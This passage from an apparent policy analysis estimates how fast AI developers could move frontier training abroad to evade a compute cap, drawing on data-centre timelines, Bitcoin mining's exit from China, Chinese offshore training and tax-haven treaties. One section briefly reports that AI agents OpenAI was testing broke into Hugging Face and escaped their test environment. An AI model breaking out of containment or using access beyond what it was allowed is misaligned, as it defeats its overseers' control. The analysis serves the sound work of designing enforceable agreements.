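Colossus 2 is a better guide to what a determined builder can do at the present scale. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site's first 110,000 GB200s came online less than eight months after land clearing began. The Texan site is closer to normal. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of clearing to May 2024 and the first working building to September 2025, about 16 months later, and a later pair of buildings seems to have taken about as long each. Quartz (2026), citing a trade magazine, gives 18 to 36 months for site selection, construction and commissioning, which includes planning that satellite images don't show.

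Forecasts made during construction tend to underestimate how long a data center will take to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from groundbreaking to 1 GW of total site power, including cooling and other overheads, across the sites studied. The one-year figure was a projection for Colossus 2, but later estimates suggest that the site passed 1 GW between April and June 2026, 13 to 16 months after work began. Abilene is estimated to pass 1 GW in about November 2026, four months later than forecast. Both dates assume the paper's typical ratio of 1.3 watts for the whole site to each watt for the computers.

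Getting electricity is often the slowest part of setting up a new site. Large electrical transformers take an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and new transmission lines in the United States take five to ten years, according to Quartz. xAI avoided the wait at Colossus 2 by installing gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Others would struggle to do the same now, because some buyers face a seven-year wait for turbines.

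A hub with spare power and a government eager to approve projects might build faster. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists quick connections and simple permits among the attractions of some host countries, but adds that the United States already provides power unusually fast. The UAE has shown no speed advantage so far. Even if Stargate UAE's first phase opened on the expected date, it took slightly longer than the first building at Abilene, though it is about twice the size.

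A developer might also find a nearly complete building abroad. Epoch AI assumes it takes 150 days after the roof is finished to fit out the interior, install racks, connect the network and begin operating. On that assumption, the developer could start in about five months if power and cooling were also ready. The final stage can go faster. According to ambitioncapital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, xAI began training only 19 days after racks arrived, but the source is an investors' newsletter and may be describing the first racks to arrive.

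### Moving the racks

The developer could instead ship the chips it already has. This would be slower than renting an installed cluster, because workers must dismantle, transport and reassemble the equipment, but faster than starting a new site, because it avoids the wait for new chips. It only works if a suitable building already exists at the destination.

Astra's 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks of 72. Modern training racks draw 120 to 140 kW each, according to Quartz, so the destination would need about 180 MW of power and matching cooling. At about 1.4 tonnes each, the racks would weigh nearly 2,000 tonnes and need perhaps twenty flights by a large cargo aircraft, which might take a week or two. Installation would take longer, since Epoch AI considers three months enough to fill one Abilene building with about 50,000 GB200s. If crews worked on two such buildings at once, the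 whole move might take three to six months. This estimate is based on installation times rather than an actual move.

Moving the chips would also be hard to hide and easy to prohibit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras, chiefly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. Small numbers might still get out, since individual H100s are portable enough to smuggle, as Brookings notes. But a developer with a copy of its checkpoint has little reason to move its own chips if it can rent others elsewhere.

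### Adapting the software and connecting the staff

Training software divides a model among thousands of chips, and the best division depends on how many chips there are and how they are connected. Engineers moving a run to a different cluster would have to divide the checkpoint again, find faulty machines and check that the model kept improving as before. If the new cluster had the same kind of chip, an experienced team might need a few days to a few weeks. According to Huang and Lin, the Chinese company spent more than eight weeks preparing its data and adjusting its training program before anyone flew out, because it expected major changes to be difficult once the data had left China. A developer with a good network link would not face that difficulty.

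Switching to a different type of chip would take longer, perhaps one to six months, because engineers would have to rewrite and test much of the code that controls the hardware. This affects some developers more than others. Google trains on chips it designs and Amazon installs its own Trainium chips, while Microsoft, Meta and xAI mainly use Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI. The hubs also mostly use Nvidia chips, so OpenAI could resume an interrupted run in Abu Dhabi on familiar hardware. Google would probably have to adapt its software or find some of its own chips abroad.

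Staff working from the home country would need accounts and a secure connection, which should take days to set up. The data centre's own technicians would replace failed parts. The developer may also need a local company. The Chinese developer first rented through a Singaporean subsidiary, then registered a firm in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors at the data centre's request. If the parties made it illegal to help a restricted project from the home country, some employees would have to emigrate. Visas and family decisions could add months, and the developer might lose some staff.

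### How companies paused training in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's response is an example of how a developer stops and restarts frontier training. The company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it restored a limited way of executing code "fairly quickly", then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume.

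Some frontier training, including part of Astra's, stopped for two weeks. OpenAI held back larger runs of reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model learns by trial and error. Fortune (2026) reported that these runs were still on hold on 18 August, while smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued. OpenAI restarted one large run on 28 August. Anthropic also halted part of its training, suspending its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August.

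These cases make it plausible that a developer can stop a large run and resume it within weeks. They are less useful for estimating how long a move would take. OpenAI spent the interval building new safeguards, which a developer in a hurry to evade a cap might skip. But OpenAI also kept its chips, staff and software, while a developer that moved would have to make the run work on unfamiliar machines. Reinforcement learning adds to that work because the developer must also set up the simulated computers and other environments in which the model practises.

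Both pauses were voluntary, and neither gave OpenAI any reason to move abroad. It decided what to stop and when to restart, and it kept its customers throughout. A data centre in another country would not have solved its problem, which was that its agents had escaped their test environment. These pauses are therefore not evidence that developers would stay in their home countries under a cap that their governments imposed for years.

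### What advance notice changes

Governments would need months, perhaps years, to negotiate a cap, and companies would know about the talks. In that time a developer could rent a cluster abroad, adapt its software and test the setup with a small run that was still legal. It could also send each new checkpoint there as a routine backup. Once the cap took effect, the developer might need only a few days to copy the latest checkpoint and restart the run.

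Keeping such a cluster ready could be cheap because the developer could use it to serve customers until the cap took effect. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, so leaving a cluster leased at that price idle for three months would waste $3.75 billion. The preparations would look to observers like an ordinary overseas expansion.

Advance notice of a cap or pause also makes building abroad realistic. An eight-month negotiation would leave enough time for a project as fast as the first stage of Colossus 2, and an 18-month one would leave enough for a more typical building. Investors already act on rules they expect. One who put $5 million into a fund buying servers for a Malaysian data centre told Huang and Lin that the fund's managers had urged him to "move fast before the rules tighten up".

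If governments imposed a pause overnight, perhaps after a serious accident, most developers would be unprepared to move their runs abroad. Those already renting large clusters there could still resume within weeks, but the rest would have to find chips. In a slower negotiation, the parties could get part of the same effect by agreeing at the outset to freeze large training runs and new foreign leases during the talks, though they would have to agree to this before settling how to check compliance.

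Most of the steps can happen at the same time, so the total delay depends mostly on the slowest one. Without advance notice, a developer that had to wait 90 days for another tenant's chips could copy the data and prepare most of the software in the meantime, then spend perhaps two weeks on tests. It would resume training after about three and a half months and would then still need time to finish the run.

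| Step | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a 14 TB checkpoint | 3 hours at 10 Gbit/s | Calculated from an assumed model size and connection |
| Copy 120 TB of training data | 27 hours at 10 Gbit/s | Calculated; Huang and Lin report 80 TB carried by air |
| Rent chips that stand free | Days to weeks | Estimate |
| Take over another customer's chips | 1 to 3 months, longer if the lease has no exit clause | Planned handover of Colossus 1 and a 90-day notice clause, from Axios and Willison |
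| Move installed racks to a finished building | 3 to 6 months | Estimate based partly on installation at Abilene |
| Fit out a building that has a roof | About 5 months | Standard assumption used by Epoch AI |
| Build a site, to its first large cluster | 4 months in an existing factory; 8 months for a fast project; 16 to 18 months for a typical one | Observed from satellite images and company statements, by Epoch AI and others; the UAE's 18 months is a forecast |
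| Adapt software to a similar cluster | Days to weeks | Estimate; one company took more than 8 weeks, including data preparation, according to Huang and Lin |
| Adapt software to a different chip | 1 to 6 months | Estimate |
| Connect staff remotely | Days | Estimate |
| Relocate staff | Months | Estimate |

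## Has computing moved abroad when a state restricted it?

Computing, including some AI training, has already moved abroad in several cases. Bitcoin miners left China in 2021 when the government banned mining, and worldwide mining recovered in about six months. Chinese AI developers have trained models in Southeast Asia because American export controls keep the best chips out of China. In 2026 many of Amazon's customers in the Gulf moved their services elsewhere after Iranian drones damaged its data centres. The Bitcoin ban and the chip controls are good evidence that firms will move to get around a rule, but weaker evidence about a joint cap, because the miners' main destination was the United States and the AI developers rented American chips.

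### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run machines that race to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the winner of each round receives new bitcoins. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is 10^18 guesses. Analysts can estimate the worldwide hashrate from how quickly the network finds answers, without knowing where the machines are.

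In September 2019, China had 75.5% of the worldwide Bitcoin hashrate, the computing power used for mining. Its share had already fallen to 46% by April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021), published by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The government cracked down on mining that June, and the worldwide hashrate fell by 38% during the month, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021).

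The total fell to a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June. By 21 December it was 194 EH/s, almost back to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

| Share of worldwide hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% (reported) | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
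| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

American mining grew in absolute terms, from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022, so its share did not rise only because the total had shrunk. Kazakhstan's hashrate rose from about 11 to 25 EH/s over the same months, with the June figure calculated from its share of the total.

Some of that growth would have happened without a ban. American hashrate had already risen by two-thirds in the first half of 2021, and bitcoin's high price gave miners everywhere a reason to buy more machines. The recovery in the total therefore doesn't measure how much computing left China. But fourteen large mining companies did move more than two million machines out of the country in the months after the ban, according to a Financial Times count cited by fDi Intelligence. Machines could also leave China even if their owners stayed.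 *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) reports that trucks carried processors across the border into Kazakhstan, and describes a dealer in Astana who obtained "a huge amount" of machines and quickly found buyers.

Bitcoin's design also encourages other miners to replace those that stop. The network pays out about the same number of bitcoins whatever the hashrate, so when some machines leave, the rest earn more. After a 38% fall in hashrate, each remaining unit of computing earns about 61% more (1 ÷ 0.62 = 1.61) if bitcoin's price stays the same. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) argues that total hashrate should therefore eventually return to its old level, a long-run leakage rate of 100%, unless a ban permanently lowers the price.

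AI training has no equivalent mechanism. A company in Abu Dhabi does not automatically earn more when a training run in California stops. A cap might make a forbidden model more valuable by removing its competitors, but the developer would still have to find buyers for it.

### How much mining stayed hidden in China

The zero in the table is almost certainly wrong. China's reported share was zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22% in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance points out that miners could hardly have found or built that much secret capacity in a month. Many had probably kept mining, or restarted during the summer, while hiding their location.

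They could do this because the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance infers miners' locations from their internet addresses. Most miners belong to a pool, a group that combines its computing power and shares the rewards, and the pool's servers receive each member's address. According to the Centre's account of its method, three or four pools at a time gave it country totals based on those addresses. The pools covered 32% to 38% of the worldwide hashrate, and the Centre assumed that the rest was distributed across countries in the same way.

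A miner can defeat this method with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server in another country. Ireland and Germany each appeared to have more than 4% of the world's mining in August 2021, although Rauchs saw little or no evidence of growing activity there. Miners normally avoid distant servers because an answer that arrives late may earn nothing, but the ban made hiding their location worth that risk.

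This makes the first months after the ban hard to interpret. Rauchs took a partial recovery in July and August as a sign that Chinese machines were running again overseas, but some of them may have been running in China behind foreign addresses. American growth after September is stronger evidence of a move abroad, because by then many Chinese miners were openly using Chinese addresses again.

Hidden mining has continued in China. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), from the mining-services company Luxor, put the country's share of the world total at 14.1% in the last quarter of 2025. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) put it at 12.2%, or about 115 EH/s, by the third quarter of 2026. According to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, Luxor combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the spread of the software that runs on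 them, so its estimates don't depend on internet addresses alone. The estimates are still uncertain because people are trying to hide the mining.

For comparison, the world's hashrate in August 2021 was about 121 EH/s. Newer machines make many more guesses for the same electricity, so China's hidden industry uses far fewer machines and much less power than that comparison suggests. Still, the government has not eliminated a banned form of computing from its own territory in five years. A leakage rate would not include any of this domestic computing.

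The Cambridge researchers say that underground miners rely on off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites. This arrangement suits mining unusually well because each machine works alone.

### Why mining machines are easier to move

A mining machine needs little more than electricity, ventilation and an ordinary internet connection. Its owner can switch it off, drive it to another country and switch it on again without losing any work. It can start earning money before the rest of the shipment arrives.

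Chinese miners were already moving their machines every year. According to Rauchs, Sichuan's share of the country's mining in 2020 rose from 14.9% at the start of the rainy season, when hydropower becomes cheap, to 61.1% at the season's peak, while Xinjiang's share fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

AI clusters are much less portable than mining rigs, because a large training run needs most of its chips working together over very fast links, with dense power and cooling. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, also told Philpot that miners can power down instantly when the grid is short of power, which AI data centres can't yet do. A country with cheap but unreliable power can therefore be a good place for mining but a poor one for a training run.

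Unlike the miners, who had to ship or sell their equipment, an AI developer can leave its chips behind, copy a checkpoint and rent machines abroad. AI training could therefore recover in less than the six months that mining took.

The miners' experience in Kazakhstan also shows that a host country can become unreliable. The country's hashrate peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021, before power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work. The government then raised their taxes and began cracking down on unregistered miners. One company, Xive, closed its farm in the south in November 2021 because of electricity shortages (McGregor 2021, *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned*). Another, BitFuFu, had shipped 80,000 machines from China to Kazakhstan but soon decided to relocate to North America, according to Forkast.

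Russia had abundant energy and a border with China, yet its hashrate fell between August 2021 and January 2022. The Cambridge researchers suggest that the Russian central bank's campaign to outlaw mining may have deterred miners. A permissive law was evidently not enough to attract them. An AI developer spending billions of dollars on a cluster would have more reason than a miner to worry about a change of policy.

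### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

The closest precedent for leakage under a cap is the training that Chinese companies already do abroad. By late 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Two people with direct knowledge said that offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the United States moved to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

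Neither company responded to the newspaper, and the report doesn't give the number of chips. The models were among the best in the world, so the runs probably exceeded 10^24 FLOP, as DeepSeek-R1's did. The report does not help determine whether the runs would exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

The Wall Street Journal describes a complete training project by the engineers who carried hard drives to Malaysia. They returned with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights, according to Huang and Lin. Their employer had first used the same data centre in July 2024, well before the H20 restriction. After Nvidia and its sellers began checking more strictly who used their chips, the company kept training in Malaysia but set up a local firm, which it and the data centre thought might attract less scrutiny. The engineers also divided the drives among four suitcases to avoid raising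 suspicion at customs.

Other reports show only that a Chinese company had access to chips. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, got access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia under a deal worth around $100 million, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom*. The operator bought the chips, in 32 GB200 racks, only after it found its Chinese customer. INF Tech could have used them for training, answering queries or both. At the rate assumed earlier, a single training run on all of them would pass 10^24 FLOP in about five days.

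Chinese companies also use Southeast Asian data centres to serve customers outside China, The Irish Times reports, and they are turning to Chinese chips for answering queries. Growth in the region's data centres, or in Chinese companies' leases there, therefore does not measure offshore training. Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024, but those chips were for both Western and Chinese customers.

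Some training stayed in China. DeepSeek was training there on Nvidia chips that it had bought before the export bans, and was working with Huawei on Chinese replacements. Companies that adapted a model to a Chinese client's private data also had to do so in China, because they may not take such data out of the country. Neither newspaper estimated what share of Chinese training had moved, and the layers of intermediaries between Nvidia and the final user would make any estimate difficult.

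### The law on renting chips

American law has treated renting a chip differently from shipping one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not count cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company barred from buying an advanced chip could therefore use the same kind of chip in somebody else's data centre.

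The Biden administration had proposed limits on how many chips each country could buy, with security conditions that could have included a ban on Chinese users. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would scrap those limits. It also issued guidance warning American companies to take steps to stop customers from using their chips to train Chinese models. A data-centre operator in Singapore told the Financial Times that the business was "all legally compliant". Huang and Lin found it unclear whether anyone was violating the rules or the guidance.

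Congress has tried to end the distinction. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would allow BIS to require licences for remote use of controlled chips and to penalise violations. The bill still needed Senate approval and the president's signature. On 26 June two members of the House introduced a narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Its sponsors said foreign customers could still rent restricted chips, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that export controls were still in dispute in Washington when Trump and Xi met there in September.

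In November, the Commerce Department restricted chip shipments to Southeast Asia and Brazil without new legislation. The restriction should make it harder for operators in Malaysia and Indonesia to expand for Chinese customers, but restricting shipments does not remove the chips already installed. It is too recent to tell whether Chinese companies have reduced their training abroad.

This case involves the activity that a cap would restrict, and the companies moved for the same reason that companies evading a cap would, to get access to chips. But they were evading another country's rule, and their own government had not forbidden them to train large models. Their engineers could prepare a project in China and bring the finished weights home. Under a joint cap, that work might be illegal in China too.

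### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that hosted American bases. In early March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE, and another drone damaged a third facility, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn 2026), as well as ride sharing, food delivery and business software (*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*).

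AWS divides each region into availability zones of one or more data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. After the first Bahrain zone was damaged, AWS advised customers to move to other regions. Most did so before a second zone failed in April and the whole Bahrain region went offline, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, so they moved within one to two months. AWS refers only to "most customers", so it is unclear which of the disrupted banking, payment or delivery services were among them.

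AWS at first expected repairs to take months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. On 15 September it announced that data and resources customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones, were permanently lost. Most customers of that UAE zone had resumed operations in other regions using backups or data they could still copy, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised a further update on Bahrain in early 2027.

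This is weak evidence about how fast a large training run could move. A bank's payment system needs far fewer machines than a frontier run, and AWS already had working regions elsewhere that offered similar services. A developer looking for 100,000 connected chips would have far fewer places to go. AWS was also helping its customers leave, and no government was trying to stop them.

The strikes could make a developer less likely to choose the Gulf. A company could protect its checkpoint by keeping a copy elsewhere, but a destroyed cluster would be much harder to replace. The UAE has since been reconsidering the design of its Abu Dhabi campus, and an evader that expected to be attacked might prefer Malaysia. The same war also hit Iran's Bitcoin miners, whose hashrate fell from roughly 9 to 2 EH/s and had not recovered by the third quarter of 2026, according to Philpot.

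### How a joint cap would differ

| Case | Why computing moved | What moved, and how fast | What stayed behind | Likeness to training under a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, from 2021 | China banned it | More than two million machines within months; worldwide total recovered in just under six months | Hidden mining, about a fifth of the world total in January 2022 | A ban on the activity itself, but the machines work alone |
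| Chinese AI training, from 2024 or earlier | The United States restricted chip sales | Data and some runs; a steady increase reported from April to November 2025 | DeepSeek's training and work with private data | The same activity, but the home government allowed it |
| AWS in the Gulf, 2026 | Iranian strikes | Most Bahrain customers' services, in one to two months | Data with no copy elsewhere, now lost | Ordinary cloud services, with no rule to evade |

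The miners and the AI developers both took advantage of a disagreement between Washington and Beijing, because in each case one of the two governments was content to let the computing continue. China banned mining while the United States allowed it, and American hashrate then grew by about 45 EH/s in seven months, roughly three times the growth in Kazakhstan. The United States restricted chip sales to China, while Beijing encouraged its companies to keep up in AI.

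Under a joint cap, a developer could not escape the limit by moving from one of these countries to the other. It would have to go to a third country, where it would probably still depend on chips whose sale the United States controls. Both governments would also have a reason to watch for such a move. These obstacles should make leakage slower and rarer than the Bitcoin case alone suggests, if both governments enforce the agreement against their own companies.

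They would not remove third countries' existing clusters. Chinese developers found data-centre owners in Malaysia and Indonesia willing to serve them despite American pressure, and other American or Chinese developers could approach the same owners. A joint cap would put more pressure on the host countries, but it would also leave them as the only places where a developer could legally train a model that neither the United States nor China allowed.

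## What do tax havens show about agreements that leave some states out?

When rich countries pressed tax havens into signing information-sharing treaties in 2009, money moved to the havens that had signed the fewest, and the total held offshore barely changed. A later agreement covering more than a hundred countries did better and may have closed up to 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap, although the United States never joined. Tax havens, which attract foreigners' money with low taxes or secrecy, resemble compute hubs because both can profit from rules that bind other states. But moving money doesn't require the chips and electricity that training does, so the record of tax havens is probably too pessimistic a guide to a high cap on training. It is a better guide to a low cap, which would also restrict smaller training runs that need less of both.

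### The treaties of 2009

In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, told each haven to sign at least 12 treaties on exchanging tax information or face sanctions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed 42 havens that fell short, and within five days all havens had promised to comply. They signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens and did nothing for the countries losing tax revenue.

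The treaties were also weak. A tax authority could request information only about a particular taxpayer it already had well-documented reasons to suspect. The United States made 894 requests between 2006 and 2010 under more than 80 treaties, while a single Swiss bank admitted in 2008 that it had over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, measured how the treaties affected bank deposits. The Bank for International Settlements, which collects banking statistics from central banks, gave them confidential quarterly figures on how much the residents of each country held in each of 13 havens, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. The figures covered the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. When a pair of countries such as France and Switzerland signed a treaty, they compared the change in deposits with the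 change for pairs that had no treaty. This controls for lasting differences between pairs and for shocks that hit every pair at once, such as the financial crisis.

A treaty reduced deposits by about 11% on average. Some deposits belonged to companies that the treaties did not affect, so tax evaders' deposits fell by more. If evaders owned half of the total, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, their deposits fell by about 22%. Most of the evaders' money stayed where it was, perhaps because the chance of getting caught was still small.

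Much of the money that did move went to other havens. Each additional treaty that a country such as France signed raised French deposits by 1.2% in each haven that had no treaty with France, but not in havens that had one. Between 2007 and 2011, foreign deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. Total deposits in havens stayed near $2.7 trillion.

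Johannesen and Zucman do not calculate a leakage rate, but their estimates imply one. Suppose French residents hold $100 million in havens, $10 million of it in a haven that signs a treaty with France. An 11% fall removes $1.1 million from that haven. If the other $90 million grows by 1.2%, the other havens gain $1.08 million, a leakage rate of 98% of what the first haven lost. In one of their regressions, the fall is nearer 14%, which would make the rate about 80%. Both rates are rough, because the estimates behind them have wide margins of error.

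The evidence that treaties caused the fall in deposits is fairly good, because deposits that banks hold with one another, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not respond to the treaties. The evidence on where the money went is weaker. When Johannesen and Zucman controlled for all year-to-year changes in each country and each haven, they still found the fall but could no longer detect the movement to other havens. In one well-documented case, after France and Switzerland agreed to exchange information, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people was taped discussing $160 million in undeclared Swiss accounts. He suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France.

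The target of 12 treaties made the problem worse. A haven came off the OECD's list once it had signed 12, so it could choose whichever partners it liked and had a reason to stop at 12. The parties to a cap would make the same mistake if they measured progress by the number of signatories, because Malaysia's signature would matter more than those of a hundred states with no large data centres.

### What automatic exchange achieved

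In 2014 governments agreed on a much stronger system, the Common Reporting Standard. Every year, banks report the accounts of foreign residents to the local tax authority, which passes the details to the account holder's home country, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. Countries began to apply the standard in 2016, and 125 tax administrations were taking part by 2025.

Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, compared foreign deposits in havens with those in other countries between 2014 and 2017. They found that the standard reduced deposits in havens by 11.5%, and that the United States, which had not joined, became an attractive place to move deposits.

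The United States requires foreign banks to report Americans' accounts under its own system, so it gets much of the information it wants without joining the Common Reporting Standard. *A Call to Action* (Spengel, Casi and colleagues, 2019) argued that other governments should press it to join, though it was still outside in January 2026. The G20 could threaten Guernsey with sanctions, but it would be much harder to threaten the United States, the world's largest financial centre. If a cap on AI training began without the United States or without China, its members would likewise find it hard to pressure the missing country into joining.

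Deposits are an incomplete measure of success, because people can start paying tax on money they keep offshore. This seems to have happened on a large scale. According to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026), offshore wealth has not fallen since the standard came in, but much less of it is hidden. Before the reforms, owners failed to report more than 90% of it. Research with the Danish tax administration estimates that automatic exchange closed about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap.

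That result is encouraging for a cap. Havens kept most of their banking business but lost much of their secrecy. Similarly, a hub could keep its data centres and foreign customers as long as the parties could see what the largest clusters were doing. A hub might accept this oversight more readily than a demand to close.

Denmark may not be typical. The wealth havens report is still about 40% below estimates of what they hold. Enforcement also varies, and research that Parrinello summarises found that strong enforcement by havens increased the return of money by up to 73%, while weak enforcement had no effect. An agreement might therefore change very little if a hub signed it but never checked its customers.

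Several of the remaining loopholes have close parallels in data centres. A company opening an account tells the bank whether it is an active business or only holds investments, and only the second kind of company must disclose its owners. The bank is supposed to check the answer, but it may accept a false one to keep the client. A data-centre operator would be in the same position if it had to ask its tenants whether they were training models or serving customers.

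A bank can also pass its reporting duty to someone else. Leaked data from a large bank in the Isle of Man show that it did not have to report 81% of the wealth held by its clients from countries in the scheme. That duty fell to funds, trust companies and wealth managers, some of which the clients controlled. Developers can rent compute through intermediaries too. If operators had to identify only their direct customers, they would not have had to identify the Chinese developer in Malaysia, which rented through a local company.

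The standard did not cover real estate, so some people avoided it by buying real estate instead. About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or roughly $45 billion, went into British real estate. Under a cap on pre-training, developers might likewise put more compute into whatever the agreement left out, which is one argument for MIRI's separate limit on post-training.

### Closing havens one at a time or together

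If some havens stop offering secrecy, the rest face less competition and can charge more. *Fighting multiple tax havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2012) argues that this makes each remaining haven more expensive to persuade to stop, so governments should deal with all the havens at once.

Their model has one high-tax country and two havens. In an example with invented numbers, residents of the high-tax country own $1,000 billion. They will never move $800 billion of it. Another $20 billion will go only to haven A and $20 billion only to haven B, perhaps because the owners speak the language or live nearby. The last $160 billion goes wherever the charge is lowest. The high-tax country taxes capital at 10%. The havens charge a fee for secrecy, which cannot exceed 10% because investors would otherwise keep their money at home and pay the tax.

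While both havens are open, they undercut each other to attract the $160 billion. Each earns $2 billion on average, the same as it would make by charging the full 10% to its loyal customers alone. If A closes, B can charge 10% to everyone still willing to leave. That is $180 billion of capital, so B earns $18 billion.

| Billions of dollars | Both open | Only B open | Both closed |
|---|---|---|---|
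| Tax the country collects | 80 | 82 | 100 |
| Fees its residents pay to havens | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| Compensation the country must pay | 0 | 2 | 20 if it closes them in turn, 4 if together |

In the model, the country pays a haven to close, and the haven accepts if the payment matches the profit it would lose. Haven A settles for $2 billion. Haven B then wants $18 billion, because it is now the only haven left. The $20 billion total uses up all the extra tax the two closures bring in. But if the country makes a single offer that lapses unless both havens accept, neither can hope to be the last one open, and each settles for $2 billion.

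Closing only A is worse than doing nothing. The government collects $2 billion more in tax but pays all of it to A as compensation, while residents pay $16 billion more in tax and fees. The joint deal also costs residents $16 billion, but it leaves the government $16 billion better off after compensation. The joint deal is a gain because, in the model, public revenue counts for more than private income. That assumption also explains why the country keeps its tax at 10%.

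A joint offer can still fail, because if each haven expects the other to refuse, neither loses anything by refusing. Elsayyad and Konrad suggest a small payment to a haven that accepts even when the other does not. If governments have to negotiate with havens one at a time, it is cheapest to start with the haven whose customers are most loyal. The OECD's campaign mostly did the opposite and signed up smaller havens first. In later work on tax negotiations, Konrad finds that full coordination is least likely when governments negotiate in sequence and leave the most unpredictable country until last.

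Slemrod and Wilson (2009), in *Tax competition with parasitic tax havens*, are more optimistic about partial success. In their model, high-tax countries use resources to try to keep money from moving to havens, and eliminating only some of the havens still makes those countries better off. Abolishing a small enough number of the larger havens benefits every country, including the remaining havens.

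The two models differ mainly in how they treat competition between havens. In Elsayyad and Konrad's model, closing one haven lets the surviving haven raise its fee to the maximum, and the high-tax country's own residents pay that fee. The high-tax country must also compensate the haven that closes. In Slemrod and Wilson's model, a partial closure brings savings and gives the surviving havens less pricing power, because the model does not focus on price competition between havens or on the cost of buying one out.

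As in Elsayyad and Konrad's model of tax havens, the last compute hub outside a cap could charge a lot for restricted training, so it would want a lot in return for joining. Their conclusion that closing only some havens does harm applies poorly to compute hubs, because high fees are a loss in their model only when the country's own residents pay them. The parties to a cap would welcome higher fees, since fewer developers could afford to evade it. In the model, a higher fee never sends capital home, because the fee cannot exceed the tax rate. A hub could charge up to whatever a forbidden model was worth to the developer.

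Closing some hubs would therefore probably help, even though it would make the others harder to recruit. Both models also favour dealing with the larger havens early, though for different reasons. That order suits a cap, because the largest site available to evaders determines how large a training run they can do.

### Why havens tend to be well governed

People choosing where to hide money also need to trust the place that holds it. Dharmapala and Hines (2009), in *Which countries become tax havens*, found that about 15% of countries are havens and that most tend to be small and affluent. Better-governed countries were much more likely to be havens, even after controlling for other factors.

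The same reasoning should apply more strongly to training. A depositor who loses confidence in a country can move the money in a day, but a developer would have to leave behind a cluster that may have cost billions of dollars. The developer also has to trust the host with its model weights. The most likely hosts for a very large restricted training run are therefore countries with reliable courts, steady policy and good electricity supplies.

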